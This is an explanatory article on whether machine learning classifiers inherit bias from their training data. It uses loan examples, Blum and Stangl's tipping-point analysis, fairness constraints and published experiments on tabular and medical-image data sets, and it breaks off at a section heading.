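# Does a machine learning model inherit the bias in its training data?

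## What counts as bias in data, and what would it mean for a model to inherit it?

A machine learning model derives its rule for making decisions from past examples. A model that learns from biased examples often makes biased decisions, but not always, despite the saying "bias in, bias out." The model may copy the bias, enlarge it, shrink it, show no trace of it, or be biased in the opposite direction, depending on how the bias got into the examples, how strong it is, and what else the examples contain.

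The saying "bias in, bias out" adapts an older one, "garbage in, garbage out", which Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, trace to a 1957 article about army mathematicians and their computers. Mayson's 2019 law article on crime prediction, *Bias In, Bias Out*, credits its title to Maron Deering and argues that an unequal past necessarily yields unequal predictions. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, had earlier made the weaker claim that flawed data allow algorithms to "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", and later work supports the weaker claim. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, cite both articles for the saying and describe conditions under which it fails. Gu and Oelke (2019), in *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, argue that a model need not pick up every bias in its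 training data, since a bias may be too weak to take effect.

### From loan records to decisions

A bank might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each past applicant, it has *features*, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. It also has a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give, which is 1 for a good risk and 0 for a bad one. These pairs of features and labels are the *training data*. The bank keeps a separate set of labelled applicants as *test data*, to see how the model does on people it did not learn from. In this example, the applicants belong to two groups, A and B, and any prejudice in the bank's history was against B. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, race or age, is the *protected attribute*.

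A *classifier* is a rule h that takes an applicant's features x and returns 1 or 0. In the simplest case, fitting a classifier means searching a family of possible rules for the one that makes the fewest errors on the n training examples, that is, the one that minimises

(1/n) × (number of applicants i for whom h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the recorded label. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in the formula separates a correct label from a wrong one. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, made the point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission: a computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

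A classifier does not necessarily reproduce the proportions in its training data, and a bias in the labels can change none of its decisions about a group or all of them. Suppose that twelve past applicants from group B look identical on paper and that eight of them repaid. A rule based on those features has to treat all twelve alike. Accepting them produces four errors and refusing them produces eight, so the best rule accepts. Now suppose a prejudiced clerk records one of the eight as a bad risk. Judged by the altered records, accepting produces five errors and refusing produces seven, so the best rule still accepts. If the clerk does this to three of the eight, accepting produces seven errors and refusing produces five, so the best rule refuses all twelve. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analyse this threshold effect in a general model, where a partial bias can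 lead the fitted classifier to reject everybody in group B.

Many models return a score, which a later step turns into a yes or no. The score R is often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means repayment is more likely. The bank picks a cut-off t and lends when R > t. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use this scheme for American FICO credit scores in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. With a lower cut-off, the bank lends to more people who will repay and also to more who will default.

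How much a bias in scores affects people depends on the cut-off. If biased data lower every score in group B by 0.1 and the bank lends above 0.6, an applicant who falls from 0.85 to 0.75 still gets the loan, but one who falls from 0.65 to 0.55 does not. If most of group B scores far from the cut-off, the bias will change few decisions. But if the bank also uses the score to set the interest rate, every borrower in the group will pay more interest.

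### Two meanings of the word

In statistics, bias is systematic error, the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value. In the social sense, bias is unfair treatment of a group. A model that overestimates everyone's chance of default by five percentage points is statistically biased but may treat no group worse than another. The two kinds of bias can diverge even within one model. Rambachan and Roth describe a case in which the same change makes a model's predictions less accurate for a group and more favourable to it.

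Researchers disagree about which meaning of "bias" to use. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski want to reserve the word for systematic error, which excludes a real, well-measured difference between populations, however prejudicial. Much of the fairness literature uses it more broadly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from an ISO standard, under which data biases are properties of data that, if unaddressed, lead to systems that perform better or worse for different groups. But if a property counts as a bias only because it leads to unequal performance, then "bias in, bias out" is true by definition and can't be tested.

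A data set is biased if it misrepresents a group or ties an outcome to something that should not decide it. This definition of *data bias* describes only the data, so whether a model trained on that data treats the group differently remains an empirical question.

### How bias enters the data

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski list more than forty possible sources of bias across a machine learning project. Five forms of data bias matter most for inheritance. They behave differently, and treating them as one causes much of the confusion about the saying.

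*Label bias* means that recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group, as when a clerk marks creditworthy members of group B as bad risks. Blum and Stangl model it as a one-sided error: each truly positive member of group B gets a negative label with some fixed probability, and nothing else changes. Label bias can also arise without bigotry. Ceccon and colleagues point to crime data, which reflect where police make arrests, and to medical records in which patients with poor access to care go undiagnosed.

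*Underrepresentation* means too few cases from a group, whatever their outcome. Suppose group B has 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 repaid. If half of the files go missing at random, about 30 repayers and 20 defaulters remain. The model has less to learn from, but group B's apparent repayment rate is still about 60 per cent.

*Loss of positive cases* looks similar but has a different effect. If the bank loses half of the repayers' files and none of the defaulters', 30 repayers and 40 defaulters remain, and the apparent repayment rate drops to 43 per cent. The remaining labels are all correct, but the group looks much riskier than it is. Blum and Stangl call this "under-representation bias", but Ceccon and colleagues use that name for the loss of cases regardless of outcome. The two papers' conclusions about underrepresentation therefore seem to contradict each other if the reader misses the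 difference in meaning.

*Selective labels* arise when an earlier decision-maker determined which outcomes were recorded. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if a loan officer granted the loan, so refused applicants have features but no label. The borrowers in the records may therefore differ from the refused applicants in ways the data don't record, such as the impression they made in an interview. Rambachan and Roth use this hidden selection to derive cases in which the saying "bias in, bias out" is wrong about the direction of the model's bias.

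A *misleading feature* is correlated with the outcome in the training data but should not be, or will not be, when the model is used. Researchers also call it a spurious feature or a shortcut. Gu and Oelke built an example around a company that invites job applicants who score well in both statistics and the programming language Python. In its old records, most applicants with both skills came from three universities that taught them. Although no recruiter had been prejudiced and all the labels were right, a neural network trained on those records gave weight to the university as well as to the skills, and leaned towards rejecting equally skilled people from elsewhere.

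Some lists also include historical bias, which Google's teaching material for developers defines as data that reflect the inequities of their time. Its example is house prices from the 1960s, when lending was discriminatory. Such prices may be perfectly accurate. Whether an accurate record of an unjust situation counts as biased depends on which of the two meanings of bias one uses.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not hide it

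A model can still use information about race or sex after those features are removed, if other features predict them. Hardt and colleagues call removing them "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because of these redundant encodings. A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that predicts the protected attribute. For example, names on a CV can reveal gender, and a postcode can reveal race where neighbourhoods are racially segregated.

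Several features together may reveal a protected attribute even when no single feature does, so checking columns one at a time is not enough. Ceccon and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other data. Their score was the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a widely used set of income records. For race, it was 0.69 in a set of records on reoffending and 0.68 in a set of employment records. It was above 0.99 for gender in a collection of chest X-rays, where there is no gender column in the image for a developer to delete.

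A proxy may carry information that the bank has good reason to use, so it is not by itself a fault in the data. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a firm that predicted which employees would soon quit and found that distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors. Because of residential segregation, distance also correlated with race, and Evolv dropped it, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes worrying. A proxy gives a model a way to tell the groups apart, so a bias in group B's labels can affect group B in particular instead of spreading over everyone with a similar file.

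### Measuring the difference between groups

To say that a model inherited a bias, one needs a number for how differently it treats the groups. Two measures recur in this literature. The *acceptance rate gap*, which papers call the demographic parity difference, compares the share of all applicants that the model accepts:

P(accepted | group A) − P(accepted | group B).

The *true positive rate gap*, or equal opportunity difference, makes the same comparison among deserving applicants only, here those who would repay:

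P(accepted | would repay, group A) − P(accepted | would repay, group B).

For example, a test set might include twenty loan applicants from each group. Ten in each group would repay, but the bank's records wrongly mark four of those ten in group B as bad risks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Would repay | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded as good risks | 10 | 6 |
| Accepted by the model | 10 | 6 |
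| Accepted, and would repay | 8 | 5 |

The model accepts 10 of 20 people in group A (50 per cent) and 6 of 20 in group B (30 per cent), so the acceptance rate gap is 20 percentage points. Of those who would repay, it accepts 8 of 10 in group A and 5 of 10 in group B, so the true positive rate gap is 30 percentage points.

Hardt and colleagues prefer the true positive rate gap, partly because a bank can close the acceptance rate gap without helping creditworthy applicants. In the table, lending to four more people in group B who will default would raise that group's acceptance rate to 50 per cent, the same as group A's. They also object that requiring equal acceptance rates rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay.

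But the measure they prefer, the true positive rate gap, requires knowing who would repay, and the bank may not know. Suppose a model reproduces the bank's records exactly, accepting the ten applicants in group A and the six in group B who are recorded as good risks. Measured against those records, the model makes no errors and the gap is zero, because everyone recorded as a good risk gets a loan. Measured against what the applicants would really do, the model accepts all ten good risks in group A but only six of ten in group B, a gap of 40 points. The acceptance rate gap is 20 points either way, because it doesn't use the labels. So a bank whose test data contain the same label bias as its training data can find no true positive rate gap even when one exists.

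### Five outcomes, and what each is relative to

Suppose the bank could also train a model on corrected records. This model would accept ten people in group A, eight of whom would repay, and nine in group B, seven of whom would repay. Its acceptance rate gap would be 5 points and its true positive rate gap would be 10 points. We can use this model and the biased records as reference points to distinguish the following possible outcomes for the bias.

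| Outcome | What it would look like at the bank |
|---|---|
| Copied | The acceptance rate gap is 20 points, the same as the gap between the groups in the records |
| Amplified | The gap is larger than 20 points |
| Weakened | The gap is below 20 points but above 5 |
| Ignored | The model makes the same decisions as one trained on corrected records |
| Reversed | The more the records discriminate against group B, the more the model favours it |

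The rows rely on different comparisons. Calling a bias copied or amplified means comparing the model's predictions with the recorded labels, which the bank has. (Researchers have several formal measures of amplification, and they do not always agree.) Calling it ignored or reversed means comparing the model with another trained on data with less bias or none, which the bank usually lacks outside an experiment. Predictions can also be compared with the true outcomes, and the conclusion can depend on which comparison is used. In the worked example, the model copies the bias exactly if the records are the reference. If the true outcomes are the reference, its whole 20-point gap is unwarranted, because those outcomes are the same in both groups. The model trained on corrected records still has a 5-point gap, so the bias accounts for the other 15 points.

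That remainder can be large. Ceccon and colleagues measured a 36-point gap in true positive rate between married and unmarried people in the Adult income data before they added any bias. A gap measured after they added bias is evidence of inheritance only to the extent that it exceeds 36 points. They acknowledge that their baseline is "unbiased" only in a narrow sense, because it is a random sample of the original records and keeps any prejudice already in them.

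The model that reproduced the bank's records without error was unfair because the records were wrong. A model can also be called unfair when it matches records that are right. If past discrimination has left group B with less wealth, its members may really default more often, and an accurate model will refuse more of them. Hardt and colleagues hold that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory. Mayson, writing about race and crime, compares prediction to a mirror and argues that bending the mirror does not help when what it reflects is unequal. Mayson proposes changing the response to the prediction instead, for instance by offering support to people at high risk. Wrong records and real inequality call for different remedies, and it is often impossible to tell from the records alone which one is present. A higher arrest rate in one group may come from more offending or from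 more policing, and Mayson points out that the actual rates of offending are generally unknown.

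## How much label bias does it take to change a classifier's decisions?

Eight of the twelve identical applicants from group B had repaid. One false label among the twelve changed no decisions, but three changed all twelve. Blum and Stangl used the same arithmetic to build a general model, which gives the exact amount of bias the training labels can contain before a classifier's decisions about a group change.

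Their population consists of a group A with accurate records and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the total. Each group has a best possible classifier, the rule that predicts true outcomes from the features with the fewest errors. Both rules accept the same share p of their group and have the same chance η (eta) of being wrong about any person. So a fraction η of the people whom the best rule accepts will default, and a fraction η of those it refuses would have repaid. These errors occur even when the records are accurate, because a borrower with an excellent file can still fall ill and default. Since p and η are the same in both groups, so is the *base rate*, the share of people who would really repay.

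Bias then enters group B's records in one of two ways. Under label bias, a clerk marks each repayer as a bad risk with probability ν (nu). Under loss of positive cases, each repayer's file stays in the data with probability β (beta), while all the defaulters' files stay. Neither process depends on anything else in the file. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so chance plays no part, and a classifier that can see which group an applicant belongs to. (A classifier that can't see this has to judge both groups' records together, which changes the arithmetic.)

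### The tipping points

Take the people in group B whom the best rule would accept. A fraction 1 − η of them repaid, and the clerk leaves a fraction 1 − ν of those labels alone, so the records show (1 − η)(1 − ν) of them as good risks. A classifier that minimises errors on the records follows the majority. It goes on accepting these people while that share is above one half, and refuses them all once

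ν > 1 − 1/(2(1 − η)).

With lost files, the repayers shrink from 1 − η to (1 − η)β, while the defaulters remain at η. The defaulters become the majority once

β < η/(1 − η).

The classifier still refuses the people in group B whom the best rule would refuse, because both biases only make them look worse. Past the tipping point, it also refuses everyone else in group B.

| Error rate of the best rule (η) | Share of repayers mislabelled at the tipping point | Share of repayers' files lost at the tipping point |
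|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none short of 100% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 33% |

The harder the outcome is to predict, the less bias it takes to change a classifier's decisions. If nearly everyone with a good file repays, it takes many false labels to make defaulters the majority in the data. If a third of them default, it takes fewer, because repayers outnumber defaulters by only two to one. Blum and Stangl illustrate this with a default rate of one third (η = 1/3) and only a third of the repayers' files kept. Of nine people with good files, six repaid and three defaulted. The remaining data has two repayers and three defaulters, so the classifier refuses everyone with a good file.

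A false label also has a larger effect than a missing file, because it takes a case from one class and adds it to the other. When η is zero, missing files never change the decision, because there are no defaulters with good files to outnumber the remaining repayers.

Error rates on familiar data sets suggest where real tasks fall in the table. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) reports that an ordinary logistic regression erred on 14 per cent of cases in the Adult income data, 25 per cent in a set of German credit records and 31 per cent in COMPAS, a set of American reoffending records. If the best possible rules had those error rates, the label thresholds would be about 42, 33 and 27 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because a better model might err less and because errors in real data aren't spread evenly.

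### Scores move before decisions do

If a model returns scores, any amount of label bias changes them. If s is a group B applicant's true chance of repaying, a model trained on the biased records learns the score (1 − ν)s. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys research on this situation, in which a data set records only some of the positive cases, as medical records do when diseases go undiagnosed. If the recorded positives are a random sample of all positives, every learned score equals the true score times the share recorded. The ranking therefore stays the same, and dividing by that share restores the true scores.

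Suppose η is 0.1, so the true scores in group B are 0.9 and 0.1, and the bank lends above 0.5. If 20 per cent of repayers are mislabelled, the higher score falls to 0.72. At 40 per cent it falls to 0.54, and the bank still makes the same decisions as it would with perfect records. At 45 per cent it falls just below 0.5, and the bank lends to nobody in the group. If the bank ranks both groups on one list, mislabelling does harm at lower rates too, because a group B applicant with a score of 0.72 ranks below a group A applicant with a score of 0.8, even though the group A applicant is the greater risk.

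Losing files also preserves the ranking within the group, but it doesn't shrink all scores in the same proportion. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a formula that in this case turns a true score s into βs/(1 − (1 − β)s), where β is the share of repayers' files that remain. This multiplies the odds of repayment by β. If half the repayers' files are lost, odds of nine to one become four and a half to one, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

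Dividing restores the scores only if the clerk is equally likely to misrecord any repayer. Bekker and Davis also describe the likelier case, in which the positives that most resemble negatives go unrecorded most often. The ranking still doesn't change in that case, but dividing every score by the same number no longer corrects them.

### When applicants differ, the jump becomes a slope

In Blum and Stangl's model, group B has only two true scores, 1 − η and η, so everyone with a good file crosses the cut-off together. Real applicants have many different scores. If a clerk mislabels a share ν of group B's repayers, lending when the biased score exceeds 0.5 is the same as lending when the true score exceeds 1/(2(1 − ν)). Mislabelling 20 per cent of repayers in effect raises the cut-off for group B from 0.5 to 0.625, and applicants with true scores between those two figures no longer get loans.

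If group B's true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share that gets a loan falls like this:

| Repayers mislabelled | Effective cut-off for group B | Share of group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.63 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.71 | 29% |
| 40% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0% |

In this case, every false label means somebody loses a loan, and each further ten points of bias leads to more lost loans than the previous ten. How flat the curve is at the start depends on how many people in the group score just above the cut-off. On real data, Ceccon and colleagues found that unfairness grew as they flipped more labels, which looks more like a gradual increase than a sudden jump.

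Even where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, a fitted model's decisions may change before label bias reaches the tipping point. Jiang and Nachum changed the label of a random 20 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to "2". About 80 per cent of the images of every other digit still had the right label, so by the majority argument an ideal classifier should have lost no accuracy. Their classifier's accuracy on true labels fell from 97.85 to 88.18 per cent. The tipping points describe the best fit to unlimited data, and a model trained on a finite sample can do worse.

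### Recovering the right decisions from biased records

Suppose the bank now considers only rules with no true positive rate gap on the training records, and picks the one with the fewest errors. Blum and Stangl prove that under certain conditions this constraint recovers the best possible classifier, even though it relies on the biased records and narrowing the choice of rules normally reduces accuracy.

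The best rule passes the test even on the biased records. The clerk mislabels some of group B's repayers at random, so the false labels remove the same proportion of the repayers the rule accepts as of those it refuses. The rule therefore accepts the same share of group B's remaining recorded repayers as before, and this share still equals the one in group A.

Under the condition, a bank that refuses all of group B must also refuse all of group A, because group B's true positive rate is then zero. Take 900 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, with η = 1/3, and suppose the best rule accepts half of each group. In group B that is 150 people, of whom 100 repaid. If the clerk mislabels 40 of those 100, the records contain 60 good risks and 90 bad ones. Without the condition, the classifier refuses all 150, because that makes 30 fewer errors on the recorded labels. With the condition,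 it would also have to refuse the 450 people in group A whom the best rule accepts. Of those, 300 repaid and 150 defaulted, so refusing them adds 150 errors. Refusing everyone therefore makes 120 more recorded errors than the best rule.

The proof also rules out compromises. The number of recorded errors changes in a straight line as one moves from the best rule towards refusing everyone or towards accepting everyone, so the minimum must lie at one of those three points. With β₊ and β₋ for the shares of group B's positive and negative cases that stay in the data, the best rule beats the other two when

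(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality rules out a classifier that refuses everyone, and the second rules out one that accepts everyone. In practice, they require group A to be large enough and the outcome to be predictable enough. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, both inequalities hold for any amount of bias that doesn't remove or mislabel every positive case.

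Similar conditions don't work as well. Requiring equal acceptance rates fails when files are missing. Suppose half of each group repays, repayment is perfectly predictable, and half of group B's repayers are missing from the data. The best rule then accepts half of group A's records but only a third of group B's, so it violates the requirement. *Equalised odds*, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, copes with missing files but not with label bias. Each mislabelled repayer whom the best rule accepts counts as a false positive in the records, which makes the rule look too lenient towards group B.

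Reweighting is a simpler remedy. The bank gives each recorded repayer in group B extra weight, until the weighted share of repayers matches group A's. In Blum and Stangl's model this works against label bias alone and against lost positives alone, but it can fail when false labels and missing files combine. In their example, outcomes are perfectly predictable and a quarter of each group repays. Of 240 people in group B, 60 repaid and 180 defaulted. The bank loses two-thirds of the defaulters' files and the clerk mislabels half the repayers, which leaves 30 recorded repayers and 90 recorded defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But of the 60 people who should get loans, 30 are recorded as repayers and 30 as defaulters, so the best rule and refusing everyone fit the records equally well. If the clerk mislabels 36 repayers, reweighting makes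 the remaining 24 count as 32, which is still fewer than 36, and the classifier refuses the whole group. The condition on true positive rates still recovers the best rule from those records, provided that group B is less than five-sixths of the population.

So whether reweighting works depends on how the bias arose. Jiang and Nachum prove that it recovers the true labels under a different assumption, that the labeller stays as close to the truth as a given amount of bias allows. In their digit experiment, reweighting restored accuracy to 96.16 per cent, though they had to supply the true frequency of the digit 2.

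### What happens when the assumptions fail

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the recovery result on simulated data. They set η at 0.4, made group B a fifth of the population and deleted varying shares of its positive cases. They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalised odds and counted how often its decisions matched those of the best possible classifier.

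The result held, but it needed a lot of data. The match averaged 98 per cent across all levels of bias with 30,000 training cases, 94 per cent with 3,000, and 84 per cent with 300. At 3,000 cases, a model trained without the constraint came closer to the best rule whenever 20 per cent or fewer of the positives were missing. The likely reason is that the constraint has little to repair when so few positives are missing, but can still add errors. In the table of tipping points, decisions at η = 0.4 flip only after a third of the positives are gone.

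Unequal base rates did much more damage. When the best rule accepted 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, and 40 per cent of group B's positives were missing, the constrained model matched the best rule on only 42 per cent of group B, worse than tossing a coin. The best rule's own true positive rates are 86 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so a constraint that requires equal true positive rates excludes it. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic, but they point to crimes for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups that offend at similar rates. The assumption is plausible there, but much less so for loan repayment if past discrimination has left one group poorer.

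Akpinar and colleagues also found that recovery failed when the rate of label errors differed between the groups. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their errors were not the one-sided kind that the theorem assumes. They also used equalised odds, which Blum and Stangl had already shown to fail under label bias.

The direction of the errors also matters. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a case in which 70 per cent of group B's negatives are labelled positive. If group B has 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, 170 people are recorded as repayers. A perfect classifier accepts only the 100 who actually repay, so its apparent true positive rate is 59 per cent, against 100 per cent in group A, whose labels are correct. Equalising the two rates can then harm group A.

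Other assumptions matter less. Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also prove that recovery still works when η varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. For populations with every possible score, they let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases, which a bank could pass to a loan officer. On the remaining applicants, the constraint recovers the best decisions under the same two inequalities if the best abstaining classifier itself has equal true positive rates.

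The remedies give mixed results on real records. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) injected Blum and Stangl's biases into the training portions of four data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, and left the test portions unchanged. Many standard fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. Two reweighting methods, including Jiang and Nachum's, remained stable, as did a method that imposes the constraint during training. Logistic regression with no fairness correction was also reasonably stable, and often fairer than many of the methods designed to improve fairness. But Sharma and colleagues injected label bias and missing cases separately, so they did not test the combination that makes reweighting fail.

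A bank could also find the best rule and then reject it because the test data share the clerk's bias. In the example with 1,200 applicants, the best rule makes 50 fewer errors about who really repays than the rule that refuses all of group B, but 30 more errors on the biased records. Fairness will then seem to reduce accuracy. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) credits this point to Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair test labels and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) designed a similar test with real outcomes. Their records of 856 school students contain both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results, so they could train models on the guesses and score them on the results. Few developers can copy this test, because data sets with both kinds of label are rare and often small.

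## Which kinds of data bias harm a group on real data, and which have little effect?

Like Sharma and colleagues, Ceccon and colleagues injected bias into real records, using seven data sets. Five are tables: Adult (incomes), German (credit), COMPAS (reoffending), Crime (violent crime rates in American communities) and Folktables (employment). The other two contain medical images, the NIH chest X-rays and the Fitzpatrick17k photographs of skin conditions. The team used Adult twice, comparing men with women and married with unmarried people, which makes eight comparisons.

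In one experiment they removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group's cases. In another they kept every case but changed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the group's positive labels to negative, the same one-sided error as in Blum and Stangl's model. A positive label means a favourable outcome, such as a high income, no new offence, or a diagnosis that leads to treatment. They changed both the training data and the validation data, a separate portion used to tune a model. They trained each model ten times without the protected attribute and averaged the true positive rate gap on unaltered test data.

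The table shows those gaps in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular datasets and neural networks on the image datasets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original gap. Proxy strength measures, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

| Data set and protected attribute | Proxy strength | Original gap | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
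|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 1 | 6* | 9* | 48* |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29* | 43* | 63* |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67* |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21* | 21* | 55* |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16* | 28* |
| German, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

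Removing 80 per cent of a group from the training data changed no gap by more than three points. Removing the whole group made a significant difference in three comparisons, and in one of those the gap shrank. When the training data contained no women, the Adult model recognised 41 per cent of high-earning women instead of 53 per cent, while the figure for men barely changed. One possible reason is that Adult records each person's role in the household, so a model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more but has no examples of wives. When the training data contained no unmarried people, the share of high-earning unmarried people that the model recognised rose from 29 to 37 per cent. Only 7 per cent of unmarried people in Adult have high incomes, against 45 per cent of married people, so a model that learns from unmarried people probably gives them lower scores.

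False labels did much more damage. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels in the Adult data widened the gap as much as leaving women out altogether. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped all of women's positive labels in the X-ray data, the share of diseased women the model detected fell from 44 to 3 per cent, while the share for men rose from 46 to 52 per cent.

COMPAS is only an apparent exception. Flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap slightly, but it also cut the true positive rate from 68 to 7 per cent in that group and from 85 to 22 per cent in the other. A support vector machine, another common type of classifier, had no gap on the same data because its true positive rate was zero for both groups.

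### Who bears the cost of false labels

False labels can harm one group or everyone, depending largely on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, 70 per cent of each would repay a loan, and nothing in the files distinguishes good risks from bad ones. The bank lends to anyone with a score above 0.5. A clerk then wrongly marks some of group B's good risks as bad.

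| Group B's repayers mislabelled | Recorded repayment rate in group B | Model can tell the groups apart | Model cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Scores everyone 0.70 and accepts all | Scores everyone 0.70 and accepts all |
| 40% | 0.42 | Accepts A at 0.70, refuses B at 0.42 | Scores everyone 0.56 and accepts all |
| 60% | 0.28 | Accepts A at 0.70, refuses B at 0.28 | Scores everyone 0.49 and refuses all |

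At 40 per cent, group B is better off with the model that has no information about group membership, because group A's correct labels offset the false ones. At 60 per cent, that model rejects everyone. The true positive rate gap is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the bias is harmless or denies a loan to every good risk in both groups.

Real features usually give the group away only in part. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, write the score for a file x as a weighted average:

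score(x) = P(A | x) × (A's recorded success rate for x) + P(B | x) × (B's recorded success rate for x).

If 40 per cent of group B's repayers are mislabelled, this score drops below 0.5 when the chance that a file belongs to someone in group B is more than about 71 per cent. The bank then refuses everyone with such a file, including people from group A whose files look like group B's.

If the model can't tell the groups apart, their relative size matters too. If group B is only a tenth of the applicants, changing all its positive labels to negative lowers everyone's score from 0.70 to only 0.63. This may explain why both groups fared so much worse in COMPAS than in Folktables, although the proxies are about equally weak in the two datasets. The disadvantaged group makes up 40 per cent of COMPAS and 11 per cent of Folktables, by Ceccon and colleagues' counts. Changing all its positive labels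 to negative lowers the overall share of positive labels from 56 to 37 per cent in COMPAS, but only from 56 to 51 per cent in Folktables.

In the four comparisons with proxy strength above 0.9, flipping every positive label added between 27 and 47 points to the gap. It added 18 or 19 points in German and Fitzpatrick17k, and at most 4 in the two data sets with the weakest proxies. Because the data sets differ in many other ways, Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within individual data sets by repeatedly deleting the feature that correlated most with the protected attribute. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the same study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, reports that cutting Adult from 13 features to 5 lowered the proxy strength for gender from 0.93 to 0.56. Flipping more labels then widened the gap by less than it had with all 13 features. The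 same happened in Folktables, where the effect was smaller to begin with.

### The same effect in medical images

Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They flipped 25 per cent of one group's positive labels in eleven combinations of data set and protected attribute, and tested the models on unaltered labels. They also measured how well a classifier could predict the group, using AUC, the same 0.5-to-1 score as proxy strength. When the AUC was below 0.9, they found no significant loss of accuracy for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

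They also checked whether the disease models had picked up information about the group by freezing each trained network and retraining only its last layer to predict the protected attribute. Networks trained on the biased labels retained more of this information when their images revealed more of it, but networks trained on the original labels showed no such relationship. A proxy therefore seems to matter when knowing the group helps a model fit its labels, as it does when label errors are one-sided.

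However, the type of image could account for some of the difference in this experiment, because every combination above 0.9 used chest X-rays and every one below it used skin or retinal photographs. One of the retinal comparisons also had the lowest AUC of all and came from the smallest data set, where a real loss is harder to detect.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. Their model had to recognise dense breast tissue. They compared groups based on which of three manufacturers made the imaging machine, which a model could identify perfectly, with randomly assigned groups, which it couldn't identify at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30 per cent of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. The table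 shows the percentage of dense images in the affected group that the model recognised.

| Group with false labels | No false labels | False labels, cut-off set on correct labels | False labels, cut-off set on biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of the images | 92 | 91 | 83 |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | 92 | 75 | 73 |
| GE (8%) | 91 | 78 | 73 |
| Hologic (89%) | 92 | 90 | 52 |

Stanley and colleagues used a common cut-off for all groups, set so that the model wrongly called 10 per cent of the non-dense validation images dense. When the affected group was small and identifiable, its scores fell but the cut-off hardly moved, so the model missed many more of the group's dense images. When the affected group was the large majority, a cut-off set on correct labels undid most of the damage. A cut-off set on biased labels did great harm. A dense image falsely labelled non-dense counted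 as an error whenever the model correctly called it dense, so the cut-off had to rise to keep the error rate at 10 per cent. When the bias affected a random third of the images, this lowered the detection rate by about nine points in all three random groups. Comparing the groups would not have revealed the bias, because it harmed them all equally.

### Evidence that missing cases do harm

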